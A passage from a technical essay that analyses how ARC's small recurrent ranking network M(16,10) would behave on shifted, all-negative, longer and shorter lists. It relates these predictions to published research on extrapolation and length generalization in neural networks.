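We can't calculate the same table for M(16,10), because that would require knowing the joint behaviour of all 16 neurons. If the weights were exact, neurons 1, 6 and 7 would still work under positive shifts, since they hold differences between numbers and the added constant cancels. Part of the constant remains when the weights are inexact. Suppose the weight from neuron 2 to neuron 7 were 0.98 instead of 1. At the end of the list (0.5, -1, 1.2, 0.9), neuron 7 would hold 0.29 instead of 0.3. If every number were 10 higher, it would hold only 0.09.

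### Lists with few or no positive numbers

Negative shifts are a problem even with exact weights, because the running maximum can't go below zero. Subtracting 5 from every number in the example list gives (-4.5, -6, -3.8, -4.1), and the correct answer is still position 3. Neurons 2 and 4 stay at zero throughout. As in the ablation of neuron 4, neurons 7, 6 and 1 then each store the newest number with its sign reversed:

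| Number read | Neurons 2 and 4 | Neurons 7, 6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| -4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| -6 | 0 | 6 |
| -3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| -4.1 | 0 | 4.1 |

The list (-3.8, -4, -6, -4.1) leaves all five neurons with the same values, although its second largest number is at position 1. On all-negative lists, the five neurons hold no information about any number except the last.

The 21-neuron design from the section on leave-one-out maxima has the same floor, and its accuracy under a shift is easy to calculate:

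| Added to every number | Lists with fewer than two positive numbers | Accuracy of the 21-neuron design |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | almost none | almost 100% |
| 0 | 1.1% | 99.0% |
| -1 | 51% | 54% |
| -2 | 98% | 12% |

If M(16,10) depends on the floored maximum as heavily as this design does, subtracting 1 from every number should reduce its accuracy by tens of percentage points. This is a conjecture, because some of its other 11 neurons may store negative numbers. But entirely negative lists are so rare in training that mistakes on them hardly affect the average loss, so training would do little to correct them.

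Neither ARC's post nor the readers' comments report accuracy on shifted or all-negative lists, although testing this would take only a few lines of code.

### Longer and shorter lists

M(16,10) can't give the correct answer if the second largest number comes after the tenth position. Its output table, W_oh, has one row for each of ten positions, so later positions have no logits. The recurrence itself could process a list of any length.

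Zeros at the start of a list have no effect, because the hidden state begins at zero and reading a zero leaves it there. Two zeros followed by ten numbers produce exactly the same logits as the ten numbers alone. The output rows therefore correspond to positions counted back from the end of the list, with the first row referring to the tenth number from the end. Even with the rows read this way, the network could be right on at most half of all lists of 20 random numbers, apart from lucky guesses, because the second largest number is among the last ten only half the time.

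The same property means the network can be tested on shorter lists, with zeros added in front to bring the length to ten. If seven zeros come before three numbers, the answer should be position 7, 8 or 9. This test works only if at least two of the three numbers are positive, since otherwise a zero is among the two largest. Lists that begin with seven zeros practically never occur in the training data, so the 95.3% accuracy can't be assumed to hold for them.

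A new output table with more rows would remove the limit on the answer, but the limits on memory would remain. Neurons 2 and 4 could keep tracking the running maximum, but drift would compound. At the hypothetical weight of 1.02 used earlier, if 49 more numbers followed a maximum, its stored value would grow to 2.6 times its true size.

The memory for positions may fail sooner. A chain of leave-one-out neurons needs another neuron for each additional position. In the made-up network that turns its state by 36° at each step, a number read ten steps ago has the same phase as one that has just arrived. M(16,10) also appears to use a spiral, but Keane describes it only on lists of ten, so we don't know what happens to the phase after the tenth step.

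### Lists with only two non-zero numbers

Keane raised the accuracy of M(16,10) to 100% by setting every number except the two largest to zero, so the model's errors depend on the other eight numbers. The traces these numbers leave in the hidden state may add up and distort the phase.

Another possible explanation is that setting the other numbers to zero removes any that were close to the second largest. In ten Gaussian numbers, the second largest averages about 1.00 and the third largest about 0.66. Setting the third largest to zero widens the average gap between them from about 0.35 to 1.00. The network may make mistakes when the second and third largest numbers are close together, however small the other seven are.

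Keeping the three largest numbers and setting the other seven to zero would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell back to about 95%, a single close competitor would be enough to explain most of the errors. If it stayed near 100%, the errors would require traces from several numbers.

Keane's test also covers a narrow range of lists. Because multiplying a list by a positive constant doesn't change the answer, a list with two positive numbers and eight zeros is described by the positions of the two numbers and the ratio between them. There are 90 ordered pairs of positions, and for each pair the test varies only the ratio. An ordinary list of ten numbers has nine independent proportions. High accuracy on the two-number lists is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on other unfamiliar lists, and no evidence of accuracy on lists that are longer or contain negative numbers.

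In about 1.1% of Gaussian lists, the second largest number is negative. Setting the others to zero then makes them larger than the number the network is supposed to find. Keane doesn't say whether he excluded these lists or still counted the original position as correct.

### Other training runs

Neither ARC's post nor the readers' comments say whether the running-maximum circuit also appears in the five other AlgZoo networks that share M(16,10)'s architecture but started training from different random weights.

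The numbering of neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their weights, doesn't change a network's answers, so neuron 2 in one network needn't correspond to neuron 2 in another. Checking for the circuit would therefore mean rescaling each network and searching all 240 ordered pairs of neurons for the pattern of weights that ARC found in neurons 2 and 4. A failed search wouldn't rule out a running maximum, since a network could spread it over many neurons.

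The proofs about scale and the number of output rows apply to all six networks, because they don't depend on the weights. The prediction about negative lists applies only to networks that store a maximum with a floor at zero.

One experiment shows how much training runs can differ outside the range of their training data. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained networks to read sequences of 1 to 40 digits, each from 0 to 4, and report the running total modulo 5. The baseline network combines a recurrent memory, which stores angles and adds to them, with attention to the last few digits.

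On sequences of 80 digits, where guessing would give 20% accuracy, seven training runs of the baseline averaged 69.21% with a standard deviation of 22.42 points. At least one run was therefore more than 20 points from the average.

Goo and colleagues then added a component to the top layer that makes small corrections to each memory update, based on earlier updates. The average was almost the same, at 70.81%, but the standard deviation fell to 8.26 points. Switching the component off after training left the average at 70.62%, so it mainly affected what the rest of the network learned. The researchers suggest that it helped training to identify which earlier updates mattered, but they say this is not established.

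These networks are much larger than AlgZoo's and solve a different task, but the spread is still a good reason to test all six ranking networks before treating any failure of M(16,10) as typical.

### Earlier work on extrapolation and counting

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied how feedforward ReLU networks behave outside the range of their training data. As inputs moved away from the origin in any direction, the networks' outputs quickly became almost linear, so they failed to extrapolate curved functions such as quadratics. They could extrapolate linear functions, but only if the training data covered all directions from the origin.

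AlgZoo's recurrent networks have no biases, so multiplying every number in a list by the same positive factor multiplies the logits by exactly that factor. The correct answer to a ranking task doesn't change either, so scaling a list up causes no difficulty. Adding 3 to every number does change the list's direction as a vector, typically bringing a list of ten to within about 18° of the direction in which all numbers are equal. Gaussian training lists cover every direction, but only about 3 in a million are that close to this one.

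Xu and colleagues also tested a maximum task. They trained graph neural networks, which process points connected by links, to find the largest number of links that any point had. Networks that added up the values from all the points extrapolated badly to unfamiliar graphs. Networks with a built-in maximum operation in their final step extrapolated well if the training graphs were varied enough. The researchers proved both results for simplified networks and proposed, as a general explanation, that a network extrapolates well if its architecture supplies the non-linear operation and training has to find only the linear steps.

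The running-maximum circuit fits this explanation. ReLU supplies the one non-linear operation each update needs, and the rest is addition and subtraction. But the proofs assume infinitely wide networks and a different loss, so they apply to a 16-neuron network only by analogy.

In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained an LSTM with ten memory values to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Training strings had up to 100 of each letter, and the network was correct up to 256. Beyond that, its learned mechanism drifted, and it rejected strings with equal numbers and accepted those with one extra b.

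Plots of the memory showed that the LSTM counted up for each a and down for each b. According to Weiss and colleagues, the steps were slightly unequal, for instance 0.99 up and 0.98 down, so the error grew with the length of the string. If the network fails once the accumulated error reaches half a count, a limit of 256 corresponds to a mismatch of about 0.002 per pair of letters. An inexact weight from neuron 2 to itself would similarly distort the running maximum in M(16,10), although the error would multiply instead of adding up.

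They also showed that a recurrent network with ReLU can count without limit by using two neurons for each counter, one for increases and one for decreases. A GRU can't, because its memory values stay between -1 and 1. The GRU they trained on the same strings began accepting strings with one extra b after only 38 a's, well within its training range.

### Recent studies of longer sequences

State-space models are recurrent networks that update their memory with a weighted sum of the old memory and the new input. Developers use them as an alternative to transformers for processing text. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied two versions of Mamba, the best-known of these models, along with related recurrent models. Mamba's training texts had 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). On longer texts, several of the models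 became much worse at predicting the next token.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that the models fail because long texts produce memory states that never occurred in training. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the spread of the memory values almost doubled between token 2,048 and token 8,192. A repaired version of the model had larger values at almost every position and still worked, so the size of the values isn't the problem in itself.

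To test the idea, they briefly continued training Mamba-2 models from different initial states instead of the usual zeros:

| Initial state in the additional training | Effect on longer texts |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement in the 370-million-parameter model, none in the two larger ones |
| Noise matched to the average and spread of real final states | Large improvement in the 370- and 780-million-parameter models, but no repair of the 1.3-billion-parameter model |
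| Final state from a different text | Repaired all three models for texts of up to 32,000 tokens |

More realistic initial states produced larger improvements, as the hypothesis predicts. After 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models could process texts of 128,000 tokens. The method worked less well for exact copying. A small model trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of the characters right on sequences of 300, and 47% when its training also used final states from other sequences.

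The same idea applies to M(16,10) on negative lists. Neurons 2 and 4 are almost never both at zero late in a training list, so training has done little to shape how the other neurons respond when both are at zero.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of recurrence. Its transformers receive the whole sequence at once and apply the same layers once for each operation. They have to track five coloured balls while pairs of people swap them. They were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps. An answer counts as correct only if all five balls are in the right place.

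| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| The same, with absolute position labels on the inputs | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Seven separate layers, no recurrence | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Larger recurrent network | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Twelve separate, wider layers, no recurrence | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The first three networks were 100% accurate on 2 to 10 swaps, so accuracy within the training range did not reveal these differences. On 40 to 80 swaps, even the best recurrent networks scored close to chance. Jung and colleagues conclude that recurrence helps only if the network can reuse the learned operation at other lengths, which absolute position labels seem to prevent.

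### Whether a known mechanism predicted the failures

Goo et al. and Jung et al. measured failures without first identifying a mechanism that predicted them. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also started from observed failures, but their hypothesis then correctly predicted which kinds of additional training would help. That is stronger evidence than an explanation after the fact, though the hypothesis doesn't describe the computation that goes wrong inside a particular model.

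Weiss and colleagues come closer. Their argument about the range of a GRU's memory implies that it must fail to count at some length. The trained GRU did fail, but much earlier than the argument requires, so the argument didn't predict the limit. For the LSTM, they identified the counter and its unequal steps, but they used the resulting drift to explain the limit of 256 rather than to predict it. Xu and colleagues proved that graph networks that only add up values would extrapolate badly on the maximum task, and their experiments showed the same. The proof covers a whole class of networks, so it didn't require finding a circuit in a trained one.

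ARC's formulas for M(16,10) let us predict some of its behavior on all-negative lists before running the network. If the formulas are accurate, neurons 2 and 4 will stay close to zero on every such list, and neurons 1, 6 and 7 will hold nearly equal values at every step. A single run could contradict this. Predicting how often the whole network errs on such lists would also require an account of the other 11 neurons.
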